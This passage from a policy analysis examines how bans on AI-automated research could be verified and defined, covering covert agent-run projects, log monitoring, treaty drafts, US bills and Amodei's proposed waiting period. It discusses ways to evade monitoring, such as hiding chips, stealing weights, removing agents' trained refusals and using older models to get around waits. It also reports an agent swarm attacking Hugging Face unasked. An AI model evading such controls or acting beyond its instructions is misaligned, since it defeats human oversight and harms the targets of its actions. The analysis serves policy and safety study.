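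If people do the research, the project uses 150 researchers from the list, and another 50 officials and engineers know its purpose. If people only direct agents, it uses 10 researchers from the list, and 20 other people know its purpose. If agents do all the research, it uses nobody from the list, and 10 officials and technicians know its purpose.

| | People do the research | People direct agents | Agents do the research |
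|---|---|---|---|
| Listed researchers in the project | 150 | 10 | 0 |
| Everyone who knows its purpose | 200 | 30 | 10 |
| Chance that inspectors interview a member within a year | Over 99.9% | 65% | 0 |
| Chance of at least one report within a year | 87% | 26% | 10% |

Interviewing a member doesn't expose the project if the member lies well, so the third row overstates what interviews achieve. Employment records would help a lot in the first case, because 15 per cent of the country's experts would be missing from their usual jobs. They would help less if only ten people were missing, because those people could be on sabbatical.

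The 1 per cent chance is probably too high for a project whose staff a government has chosen and threatened. At 0.1 per cent per person, the chance of a report within a year falls to 18 per cent when people do the research, 3 per cent when they direct agents and 1 per cent when agents do everything. Each person's chance of reporting would probably also fall as the project shrank, because a government can vet ten people far more thoroughly than 200.

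Automating the research takes compute away from the project's experiments, since the agents run on the same chips. If the agents took 400 of the 1,000 H100s, the experiments would lose two-fifths of their compute, and the project would have to hide 1,400 chips to keep the experiments at their old size. The extra chips might give away a badly hidden site, but 1,400 H100s draw only about 1.4 megawatts, too little for a satellite search to find them reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten add that small sites are also harder to find through informants because they employ fewer people and attract less public attention.

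### What agents make easier

Agents also leave evidence that people don't. A researcher can think of a better training method on a walk and tell no one, but an agent works on a computer that can record its commands, code and results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using these logs to confirm that nobody is using AI systems to break an agreement. Scher proposes checking the work for signs of banned research with classifiers, which are programs that sort text or activity into categories.

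Inspectors could examine agents far more closely than they could examine people. Software that records everything researchers do on their work computers is intrusive, and a government could use it for political repression. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections. A company that moved its research from people to agents could therefore become easier to inspect, as long as inspectors could see all of its chips.

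AI could do some of the inspecting too. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could erase an AI auditor's memory after it had read a company's secrets, which they can't do with a human auditor. Scher suggests a similar approach to code review, in which the reviewing system would reveal nothing about the code except possible violations. The hard part is proving to a suspicious rival that the review covers everything and that the company hasn't tricked the reviewer.

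Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of "AI whistleblowers", agents trained to refuse banned research and report it. A violator would need engineers to remove this behaviour or train agents without it, and those engineers might report the project themselves. But the work would probably take only a few engineers, so it would add few people to those who know about the project.

Even a fully automated project would need leaders to set its goals and people to build the data centre, maintain it and perhaps oversee the agents. Baker and colleagues give the example of a country that hides a data centre under water. It might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of building them, and that company's employees could reveal the project. A secret network of thousands of consumer computers would probably also need many accomplices.

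An electrician in a hidden data centre may not know whether its chips are doing banned research or running a permitted chatbot, but can still report that the site exists. Under the MIRI draft, an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100s is a violation whatever it is doing. As agents replace researchers, whistleblower programmes would therefore have to reach builders, suppliers and technicians, whose reports would mostly be about chips.

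*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human sources with direct knowledge will become more important because AI will make technical intelligence cheap and spread disinformation widely. That may well be true, but such sources are harder to recruit when only ten people have that knowledge.

Logs, AI auditors and trained refusals all depend on access to the chips. At a hidden site, the operators own the logs and choose which model to run. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying a research ban, especially if models become good at AI research before an agreement begins.

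### Why the starting date matters

If an agreement begins before models can do AI research, inspectors can concentrate on a few thousand human researchers while governments try to stop anyone from training a model that could replace them. Scher suggests limiting code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research ability. But nobody can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, so a model could score below that level and still turn out to be a good researcher once someone worked out how to use it.

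If an agreement begins after capable models exist, inspectors must find out whether anyone is running one on AI research, which Scher called a much harder problem in his talk. Governments would also have had more time to prepare. A government that expected inspectors in a year could set up a secret data centre before they arrived, and copying a model's weights there would take far less effort than hiding the chips.

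An agreement signed in late 2026 would fall somewhere between these cases. The think tank IFP examined the claim that AI companies are close to fully automating their research. It found evidence of rapid progress toward automation, but less understanding of how much automation would speed up AI development or what risks it would bring. Agents are already useful enough to shrink a covert team, but published evidence suggests that such a team would still need some experts.

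A successful halt would also help preserve the conditions that make monitoring people effective. If agents still need expert direction when an agreement starts, a covert project would need experts to build the first agents that don't. Inspectors would have a chance to catch the project during that period, and this is probably the main benefit of starting early. The chance would be smaller if better scaffolding alone could enable existing models to work without expert direction.

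Once capable models exist, keeping their weights secure would restore some of the value of monitoring people. A team with hidden chips but no capable model would again need human experts, whom inspectors could look for. Weights are also easier to protect than ideas. RAND notes in a report on protecting algorithmic insights that a company can keep its weights in one secure place, whereas the knowledge of how to train a model is spread out.

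States have growing reasons to steal weights. Lohn (2026) told a US commission on relations with China that China had limited motives for stealing AI until recently, but that leading models now give a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. Outsiders could not test Anthropic's Mythos when he testified, so China would have had to steal it to learn what it could do. Scher doubts that company security would withstand a well-resourced state. Governments could require better security and restrict exports of weights. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, agreed in 2013 to restrict exports of some hacking software. But governments can't recall weights that a developer has already released to the public.

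Protection against theft would work best against small groups and countries without leading AI companies. The United States and China both have such companies, so either government could get a capable model from a developer on its own territory without stealing one. If one of them ran a covert project with few or no experts, the other would have to find the project's chips to catch it.

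## How treaties and bills define prohibited automated research

Finding hidden chips is enough to expose a covert project. In a declared data centre, the same staff and chips may both serve customers and test better training methods, so inspectors need a definition that separates AI that builds stronger AI from ordinary coding help, safety work and product engineering.

The definition also has to be clear enough that researchers know before they start whether a project is legal, and that inspectors from rival countries reach the same answer from the same logs. Judges may have to apply it too, since one American bill provides for prison sentences of up to 20 years.

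Four cases are useful for testing any definition:

- **Training code.** An agent rewrites the program that trains a company's models so that it runs faster and still passes the same checks.
- **Alignment research.** Agents design and run experiments on how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, as in Anthropic's project. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend.
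- **Product data.** A company's large general model writes sample conversations, and the company uses them to train a small customer-service model.
- **Coding assistant.** Human engineers devise a new training method for their company's next general model, and an assistant writes the code they describe.

What an agreement should prohibit depends on its purpose. An agreement meant to halt progress has to prohibit both the training-code agent and the human team, because both make the next model stronger. One meant to stop only automated research should prohibit the agent but allow the human team. Few people want to ban the customer-service model, and the alignment project is the hardest to classify.

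### Definitions by effect on capability

Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI;
- training methods that work outside monitored facilities or evade the compute limits;
- advances in making AI chips;
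- better chip designs.

Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

A better training method counts only if it would "significantly increase" capability or "dramatically reduce" the computational resources needed. The draft does not quantify either phrase. Gundlach and colleagues found that most refinements to the transformer since 2017 cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, which few people would call dramatic. But eleven improvements that each cut compute by 10 per cent together make training more than three times as efficient, which is a year's progress at the historical rate. Agents can test large numbers of small changes, so a rule applied to one project at a time could miss most of their combined effect.

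The phrase "computational resources" is also ambiguous. Faster training code can perform the same number of operations in less chip time. If the phrase means FLOP, the unit the draft uses to limit training runs, then the training-code agent is legal however much time it saves. If it means chip time, a threefold speed-up might qualify as dramatic.

Scher and colleagues' notes on the article describe a wider ban, covering all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train. The notes include advances in running finished models, while the article's list mentions only training. The list is not exhaustive, so a lawyer could argue that better scaffolding for research agents falls under the general phrase about advancing towards superintelligence, but a researcher couldn't be sure that it does.

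*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has broader wording. Its Article VIII restricts any improvement in frontier training methods that would raise capability or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use", however small the gain. It has no exemption for application research, so it could cover a training technique whose only benefit is that a chatbot needs fewer chips to serve its customers. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the MIRI draft, also restricts research that increases general-purpose capabilities and sets no minimum increase.

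None of these texts distinguishes between research done by a person and research done by an agent, so they treat the training-code agent and the human team the same if their gains are equal. *The Closing Window* would let people keep running existing AI systems, on the grounds that these are not catastrophically dangerous. Inspectors would then have to detect banned research on chips that are running permitted systems.

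Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use the broadest test of effect. They want AI companies to report how much of their compute goes to improving capabilities, including all work with "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also makes AI safer. The main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running agents in support of any of these.

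Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't get large capability gains from work that falls outside the definition. But they use two different thresholds. Research may stay out of the capabilities category if its effect on capability is "minimal", while internal use of models counts as safety work if it has no "significant" effect. A company with a large alignment team could report quite different totals depending on which word it followed.

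Under their proposal, companies would log each job along with its code and data, AI and human reviewers would classify the jobs, and an outside auditor would verify the result. The company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to capability research, 30 random draws would include at least one such project about 96 per cent of the time. At a share of 1 per cent, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Splitting the work into smaller projects wouldn't help the company, because the chance depends on the total share of compute. Even when such a project is drawn, someone has to recognise it as capability research from a description the company wrote.

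### Definitions by degree of human direction

In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball proposes a much narrower target. He distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology is a key input for making more and better versions of itself, from strong recursion, in which it can autonomously plan and develop its successor. Weak recursion is common. Metalsmiths used iron to make more and stronger iron, railways carried materials for more railways, and programmers use software to write software. Ball thinks strong recursion has never happened, even among humans, since parents don't design better brains for their children.

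Ball supports laws to keep people in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact", but opposes a ban on using AI to build better AI. He considers METR's study of Anthropic good evidence of weak recursion and sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specified those tasks, in line with goals that managers had set.

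On this test, the human team with a coding assistant is plainly legal. So is the training-code agent if a person chose the program and the checks. The alignment project is less clear, because people chose the problem and the scoring but agents designed every experiment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) addresses this by requiring any claim of autonomous self-improvement to specify how much humans are involved and at which steps. People might choose the goal, approve each experiment, judge the results or decide whether to train the next model. If a law required "human control" without naming the step, companies could choose the least burdensome one.

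Naming a step doesn't guarantee that anyone does it properly. A manager who approves 100 agent proposals in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. The records would show a human decision for every proposal, and an inspector would have trouble proving that none of those decisions was real. Ball's phrase "in actual fact" describes the right standard, but a court would need evidence that reviewers met it, such as how often they reject proposals and whether they can explain the ones they accepted.

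A prohibition on models that improve *themselves* could also miss the usual case, in which today's model helps to build a different one. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, defines recursive self-improvement as one AI system designing and creating a better one, which does the same in turn. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly notes that the process can run through an arrangement of agents, people, automated tests and computers, with no program rewriting itself. In its account, the defining feature is that each cycle's improvements increase the capacity for further improvement.

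Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has planned a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that would prohibit models that "recursively self-improve", according to a summary he gave CNBC before introducing it (Stan, 2026). It would also prohibit models that alter their basic goals, containment or shutdown controls without human direction. The ban would end once federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had approved the activity. Employees who disable safeguards, logging or kill switches would face criminal penalties, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier company and report to the agency.

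The second part of the ban is easier to enforce because logs can show whether an agent changed its own shutdown controls. Whether a model "recursively self-improves" depends on how broadly the phrase is read. Read literally, it might cover nothing that companies do now, because a model that helps write its successor's training code does not itself change. A broader reading would cover Anthropic, where Claude already writes most of the merged code. A summary of the ban doesn't settle which reading applies, but the final text could define the phrase.

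In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit think tank, separates routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Classifying configurations makes sense because the same agent can be a coding assistant in one setting and run a whole research programme in another. Inspectors would therefore have to examine how a company has set up its agents, since testing the model alone wouldn't show how they are used.

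### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the matching House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar said that the legislation targets recursive self-improvement, which the article describes as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. But the bill's main provisions, a temporary pause on large models and a permanent ban on systems with certain abilities, don't depend on human input.

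The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the House version generally defines an advanced AI system as one whose training took at least 10^25 operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that number every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet public.

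Software research could continue during such a pause. Developers could keep running agents on models already on the market, and most of their experiments would fall far below the threshold, since half of Barnett's techniques took less than 10^21 FLOP. The training-code agent and the human team could both work on the next training method, as long as they tested it on smaller models. A company could also generate its customer-service data and train a small model on it. The alignment project is the most likely to break the law. Anthropic's result did not transfer cleanly to production-size models, and the next step would be to find out why by training or fine-tuning a large model, which the pause forbids.

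The permanent ban applies to superintelligence and to systems that could help create it. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have changed their description of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from early September, included any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Some people would say that existing models already qualify. The release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human abilities across most domains and omits the phrase about modification. Both versions include a second test, whether the system could disempower humanity.

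The ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" is the most important provision for automated research. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists an AI's capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions. In the release, Casar also mentions the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".

A ban on a capacity applies whether or not anyone uses that capacity. If a model can develop new AI without people, the ban covers a copy that a bakery uses to write its website as well as a copy in a research lab. Inspectors would not have to classify research projects, but they would have to measure what models can do. The phrase "modify its own functions" is also vague. An agent that edits its own notes or scaffolding arguably does this already, and on that reading the ban would cover many coding assistants.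 If the phrase means changing its own weights without help, the ban would cover far fewer.

This vagueness matters because the penalties are severe. The Standard reports fines and up to 20 years in prison for people who recklessly breach certain provisions, and a ten-year ban from the AI industry for others. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Neither version has become law. The House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The Associated Press considered the proposal unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, in a report the Los Angeles Times published as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the proposal. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy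 group, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured proposal.

### Definitions by purpose

A law could instead define prohibited research by its purpose. People usually distinguish a customer-service model from the next frontier model this way, and the MIRI draft partly relies on purpose when it exempts research "focused on specific applications". Its restriction on training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the compute limits also depends on intent.

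A company can easily disguise the purpose of its research. If it speeds up its training code, it can truthfully say that it wants to save money, and it can describe a project to improve a model's reasoning as alignment research. Agents make intent harder to establish because the person who launched one may have given it a general goal such as "make this cheaper". The logs would contain the instruction and everything the agent did, but an inspector couldn't tell from them what the company meant to do with the result.

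The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty requires everyone to assume that AI development is aimed at superintelligence if it breaks the training limits without explicit authorisation from the treaty's agency. Inspectors therefore don't have to prove what anyone intended. The presumption applies only when the training limits are broken, so it doesn't cover research done in small experiments.

The product case shows another weakness. The conversations that teach a small model to answer customers have an innocent purpose, but the company could also use them to train its next general model, which would not be innocent. Dean and Larsen would track the data instead of the purpose. Their logs record whether a model's output feeds into training, and they want companies to report separately any customer use that ends up improving a model.

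### Definitions by technique

Naming forbidden methods gives researchers the clearest warning. For example, at the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on voluntary limits for genetic engineering. These prohibited particular experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, so a scientist could tell whether an experiment was on the list.

AI research methods are hard to list completely. The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty lists network designs, training rules, data curation, data generation and ways of dividing work among chips, then adds that new methods may appear. It excludes methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. Under that definition, improving a research agent's scaffolding is not restricted, even if it makes the agent much better at research.

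A list also goes out of date. The draft's annotations mention AlphaGo, the leading Go program of 2016, whose development doesn't fit neatly into today's stages of pre-training, post-training and inference. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, notes that recursive improvement need not look like conventional AI research, since future systems might plan and program improvements directly or improve their own hardware. If an agent invented a new method, no list would cover it until someone noticed.

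The MIRI draft allows only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, so it forbids new methods without anyone having to foresee them. Extending this rule to small experiments would ban nearly all machine learning research, because the purpose of those experiments is to try new methods.

### The four cases compared

The table shows whether each kind of definition would include each of the four cases. Where published definitions of the same kind differ, the table uses the one named in brackets.

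| The definition depends on | Agent speeds up training code | Agents do alignment research | Synthetic data for a product | Human team with coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any effect on capability (Dean and Larsen) | Yes | Yes, if it helps capability at all | Unclear, since they list data generation | Yes |
| Large effect on capability (Scher and colleagues) | Depends on what "resources" means | Unknown until the result is in | No | Yes, if the gain is large |
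| Little human direction (Ball) | No, if a person sets the task | Depends on which step people control | No | No |
| Purpose | Depends on the stated reason | No | No | Yes |
| Technique (If Anyone Builds It) | Depends on the method | Yes, if it improves training methods | Yes, if the way of generating data is a frontier advance | Yes |

The test of large effect comes closest to what a general halt requires, though it allows small gains and its coverage of the training-code agent is unclear. None of the five tests would clearly prohibit the training-code agent while permitting the human team, which is the central distinction for an agreement aimed at automation.

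A rule that combined two tests would work better. It could prohibit any change that makes general-purpose AI cheaper to train or more capable, if an agent devised the change and no person did. This would cover the training-code agent but not the human team, or the customer-service model as long as its data stayed out of general training. Agent logs could help show who had the idea. But a researcher who asks an assistant for ten suggestions and picks one has in some sense devised the change, and a company could present most agent work that way.

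### Research that serves both safety and capability

Ball mainly objects that broad wording would ban a longstanding practice, since AI researchers have used AI to improve AI for years. He compares the fear of recursion to a climate movement that went from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general. He also worries that such policies would stop progress in biomedicine and other fields, where the abilities that pose risks often also bring benefits.

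The objection is strongest on safety. Ball points out that every frontier company's safety strategy relies on increasingly capable AI to monitor agents, strengthen security, and research alignment and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He thinks AI safety would be far harder without it, perhaps impossible. He works at OpenAI, which would lose a great deal under a broad ban, but the companies do depend on AI for this work.

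Much of what Ball lists would be allowed under even the broadest definition. A monitor that watches other agents for misbehaviour doesn't make any model more capable, and neither does a security agent that fixes weaknesses in a company's network. Dean and Larsen record monitoring as a separate kind of work. The overlap with prohibited research is mainly in alignment and interpretability, which Ball acknowledges can improve capabilities. A method that lets a weak supervisor train a strong model well is useful for safety, but it would also help a company train models on tasks too hard for its staff to grade.

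Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but think it is necessary in this case. They hope the restriction can have negligible effects outside AI, even if it has to be fairly broad within the field. They also argue against relying heavily on automated alignment research, because early systems capable of it may not solve alignment quickly, stronger ones would be more dangerous to build, and developers may not be able to trust or control either.

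This reply supports stopping the creation of stronger systems, but it doesn't show that using existing agents for alignment research is harmful. The harm would come from capability gains produced as a side effect of the safety work, and no published study cited in this debate measures how large those gains are.

Dean and Larsen can use a broad definition because a company that classes an alignment project as capability research can still do the work, as long as it counts the project's compute in its total. A misclassification would leave a safety team with fewer chips, whereas under a ban it could end the project or put someone in prison. The loss of compute could still be significant. If alignment work that also improves capabilities has to compete with plain capability research for the same limited compute, companies may choose the research that earns more.

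Ball and the supporters of broad wording disagree mostly about what the danger is. A ban on strong recursion is enough if the danger is people losing control of AI development, and it leaves nearly all present safety work unaffected, but it does not address the problem if the danger is speed. Ball accepts that weak recursion could increase frontier capabilities faster than ever before over the next year or so, and METR found doubled progress at a company where AI mainly assists people. To manage the risk from speed, Ball prefers embedded outside evaluators, audits, disclosure of incidents and strict security.

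### Who decides the doubtful cases

Both treaty drafts leave the hard cases to a Research Controls division, which would sort all restricted research into two classes. Countries would have to prevent *banned* research, but could allow *controlled* research if they monitored it and opened it to the division's review. The division could put the alignment project in the controlled class, which would let it continue under supervision. But neither draft gives a rule for choosing between the classes, and Scher deliberately leaves the boundary open in his later paper on verification.

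Each member country would have a representative in the division, and researchers, companies and governments could all ask it to clarify or change the categories. Because nobody can know the effect of an experiment in advance, the drafts would also require every country to have a secure channel for reporting discoveries that turn out to be restricted. An alignment researcher whose agents accidentally found a much more efficient training method would report it there instead of publishing it. Article VIII would also prohibit publishing, teaching, funding or hosting banned research.

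American nuclear law is the closest precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all information about making atomic weapons secret from the moment someone produced it, even in the private sector, unless a commission released it. Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration still decide day to day what the rule covers. Courts have never settled whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an account of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case as moot. The United States also treated cryptography as a weapon for export purposes until 1996, which held back private companies from developing and using it more widely.

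Nuclear secrets, though, concern a few materials and devices, while new training methods appear all the time. The If Anyone Builds It draft also applies the 30-day emergency rule for compute thresholds to the boundaries of restricted research, and a majority of its 15-member council could make a change permanent. On the MIRI draft's council, either the United States or China could block such a change. If one of them found a valuable new method and wanted to keep using it, that country could stop the division from adding the method to the banned list.

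## Limits proposed on the internal use of research agents

A government could restrict the models that do research instead of banning some kinds of research. Proposals of this type govern internal use, meaning what a developer does with its own models inside the company, whether or not it releases them. The best-known proposal would make a company wait before using a new model to develop the next one.

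### What release rules miss

Most rules for AI models apply when a company releases one. That works for risks that come from customers, such as a criminal who uses a model to write malware. But a model used only inside the company can still write training code, run experiments and generate data for its successor. The regulator sees only the resulting stronger model, when the company submits it for testing.

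According to the online essay *AI breakout time: a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause*, every new frontier model speeds up work on the next one, even if the company uses it only internally. The last stage before dangerous capabilities therefore takes less time than the stage before it. If governments wait until capabilities are high to call a pause, a developer who ignores it has less progress left to make and better agents to help make it.

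A pause on releases could even help internal research, because a company can give agents and experiments the chips that customers would have used to run a new model. When OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model in August, most of the freed chips went to other models within a week. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic also announced limits on internal use, and those are the limits that affect research.

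### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

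His plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to the first step.

The second essay turns this into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, lists five principles, and four of them reach models that a company has not released:

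- **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or starts using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block internal training and internal use as well as releases if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
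- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee would check whether the company's safety practices are adequate and work as described.
- **A speed limit.** For a period after a company finishes a much more capable model, it could not use that model to improve its successors.

The fifth principle, which Amodei calls pacing the frontier, would make companies meet safety thresholds before they advance further.

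This goes further than the framework Anthropic proposed in June. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (The Decoder) describes that framework, which called for outside tests covering automated research, hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The framework compared AI models to aircraft that have to pass inspection before they ship, and would have required a risk report at least every six months. A company that trains a new model every four months could finish one, use it to build the next and retire it between two reports.

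### How a waiting period works

Amodei suggests that for a period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a new model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". A qualified agency could lengthen this period substantially. He presents the wait as a way to draw a line on a spectrum that runs from AI writing code that filters data, which companies have used for years, to each model building its successor with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks no AI can do the latter yet, but that one may be able to soon.

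Analysts also call such a wait a deployment lag. Its effect depends on how often new models arrive. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and puts each one to work on its successor the day it is ready. A 60-day wait lengthens the cycle to six months, which cuts the rate of new models by 33 per cent. A 90-day wait lengthens it to seven months and cuts the rate by 43 per cent. A wait of W added to a cycle of T cuts the rate by W / (T + W).

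| Cycle without a wait | Cut from a 14-day wait | Cut from a 60-day wait | Cut from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7% | 25% | 33% |
| 4 months | 10% | 33% | 43% |
| 2 months | 19% | 50% | 60% |
| 1 month | 32% | 67% | 75% |
| 10 days | 58% | 86% | 90% |

A wait of fixed length holds back more progress as research gets faster. If all work on the successor stopped during the wait, no company could produce more than about six generations a year under a 60-day rule or four under a 90-day rule, however good its agents became. Under the same assumption, the runaway in Forethought's accelerating example couldn't happen, provided each new model brings only a limited gain.

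But work on the successor continues during the wait, using the previous model. If the new model would make research 1.25 times as fast as the old one does, then 60 days of work with the old model achieves what the new one would have done in 48. The company loses 12 days, so its four-month cycle becomes 132 days and it produces generations only 9 per cent less often. If the new model would make research twice as fast, the company loses 30 days, and if ten times as fast, 54 days. A wait therefore slows the company much more when the new model is a large improvement on the last than when it is a small one.

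Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. He assumed, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
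| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide distributions. In this model, the waits delay full automation of research by roughly the length of one wait, even though a company would probably go through several AI models before reaching it. The delay would be much longer if nothing else happened during the waits, since three generations with a 60-day wait after each would add six months.

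### What a wait leaves untouched

A company with very fast cycles could get around the minimum time between models. Suppose its newest model could build a successor in 20 days and the previous model would need 40. The older model would finish before a 60-day wait on using the newer one ended. The company could then keep producing models more than six times a year, each built with help from a model a few generations old. The wait guarantees only a minimum time between a model and any successor it helped to build.

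The rule also does not cover more efficient inference or better scaffolding for an existing model, because neither produces a new model that would trigger a wait. The wait therefore slows only one part of the software feedback loop.

The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" leaves another loophole. A company could improve its model through many small updates, none of them significant alone. An agency could close the loophole by comparing each update with the last model that completed the full waiting period. Lifland's estimate assumes that the loophole is closed, so a looser rule would gain less time than he calculates.

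Amodei's wording restricts only work that improves capabilities, so during the wait a company could use its newest model for alignment research, security or monitoring. Someone still has to decide which projects count as capability work, and the doubtful cases are the same ones that make a ban hard to define. A mistake would do less harm than under a ban, because a safety project that an inspector wrongly classed as capability research could continue with the older model during the two or three months' wait.

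A company required to wait before using a new model in its own AI research could still release the model immediately, and other developers could then use it to improve theirs. To prevent this, the wait would have to apply to every frontier developer or begin with a delay in release.

### Who would check

Embedded evaluators are the main check in both of Amodei's essays. The first describes a standing team from an outside organisation such as METR, which would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compares the team to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he writes that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows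 the practices it claims to.

*Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, from the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's since mid-October. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to bring in evaluators on the same terms.

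An evaluator checking that a wait was observed would need to know which model did which work. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose for measuring compute would also show this. Each entry for internal use of a model would record the model, the account that ran it, the time, and pointers to any research jobs it launched. An auditor could list every job the new model started during its wait and check whether any of them improved a model. One such job would be a violation, so the auditor would not need to add up chip hours.

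Logs would be less effective at enforcing limits on people. An engineer could ask the new model for help with a safety experiment, notice an idea for cheaper training in its answer, and try the idea with the older model. If the company kept the transcript, an auditor might trace the idea back to the new model, but only by reading the transcript closely and later recognising the idea in someone else's code.

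Governments currently know little about any of this. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, wants governments to require reports on how much of the research loop companies have automated. Amodei's outline lets an agency decide when to lengthen a wait, and such reports would also help with that decision.

### Immediate limits and safety gates

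The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, wants countries to press AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, without waiting for legislation, until research has made it safe. Its policy director, Brakel (2026), made this demand on 28 September in *We must pressure AI companies*, in response to a joint call by heads of state for international control of frontier models. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had already made the same demand. Brakel also wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify an agreement between the United States and China.

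The demand applies at once, with no threshold, and has no fixed end. It doesn't specify which uses of AI a company would have to give up, so a company could claim to comply after very small changes. The independent, binding oversight that Brakel calls for would check compliance, and he insists that governments must not shield the companies from liability in return. Amodei agrees in his second essay, writing that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

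Other proposals would make further development depend on evidence of safety. OpenAI has proposed requiring developers to present a safety case before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Amodei's fifth principle works in a similar way. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls such requirements safety gates, to distinguish them from speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time, and from limits on inputs such as compute.

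A gate deals directly with danger, but someone has to judge how dangerous a model is. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue, in an essay quoted by Common Dreams, that nobody can yet reliably determine what a model might do in future, so a gate could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Their colleague Lifland expects disputed judgement calls whenever a government blocks a model. He still supports the power to block, because he trusts companies even less to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

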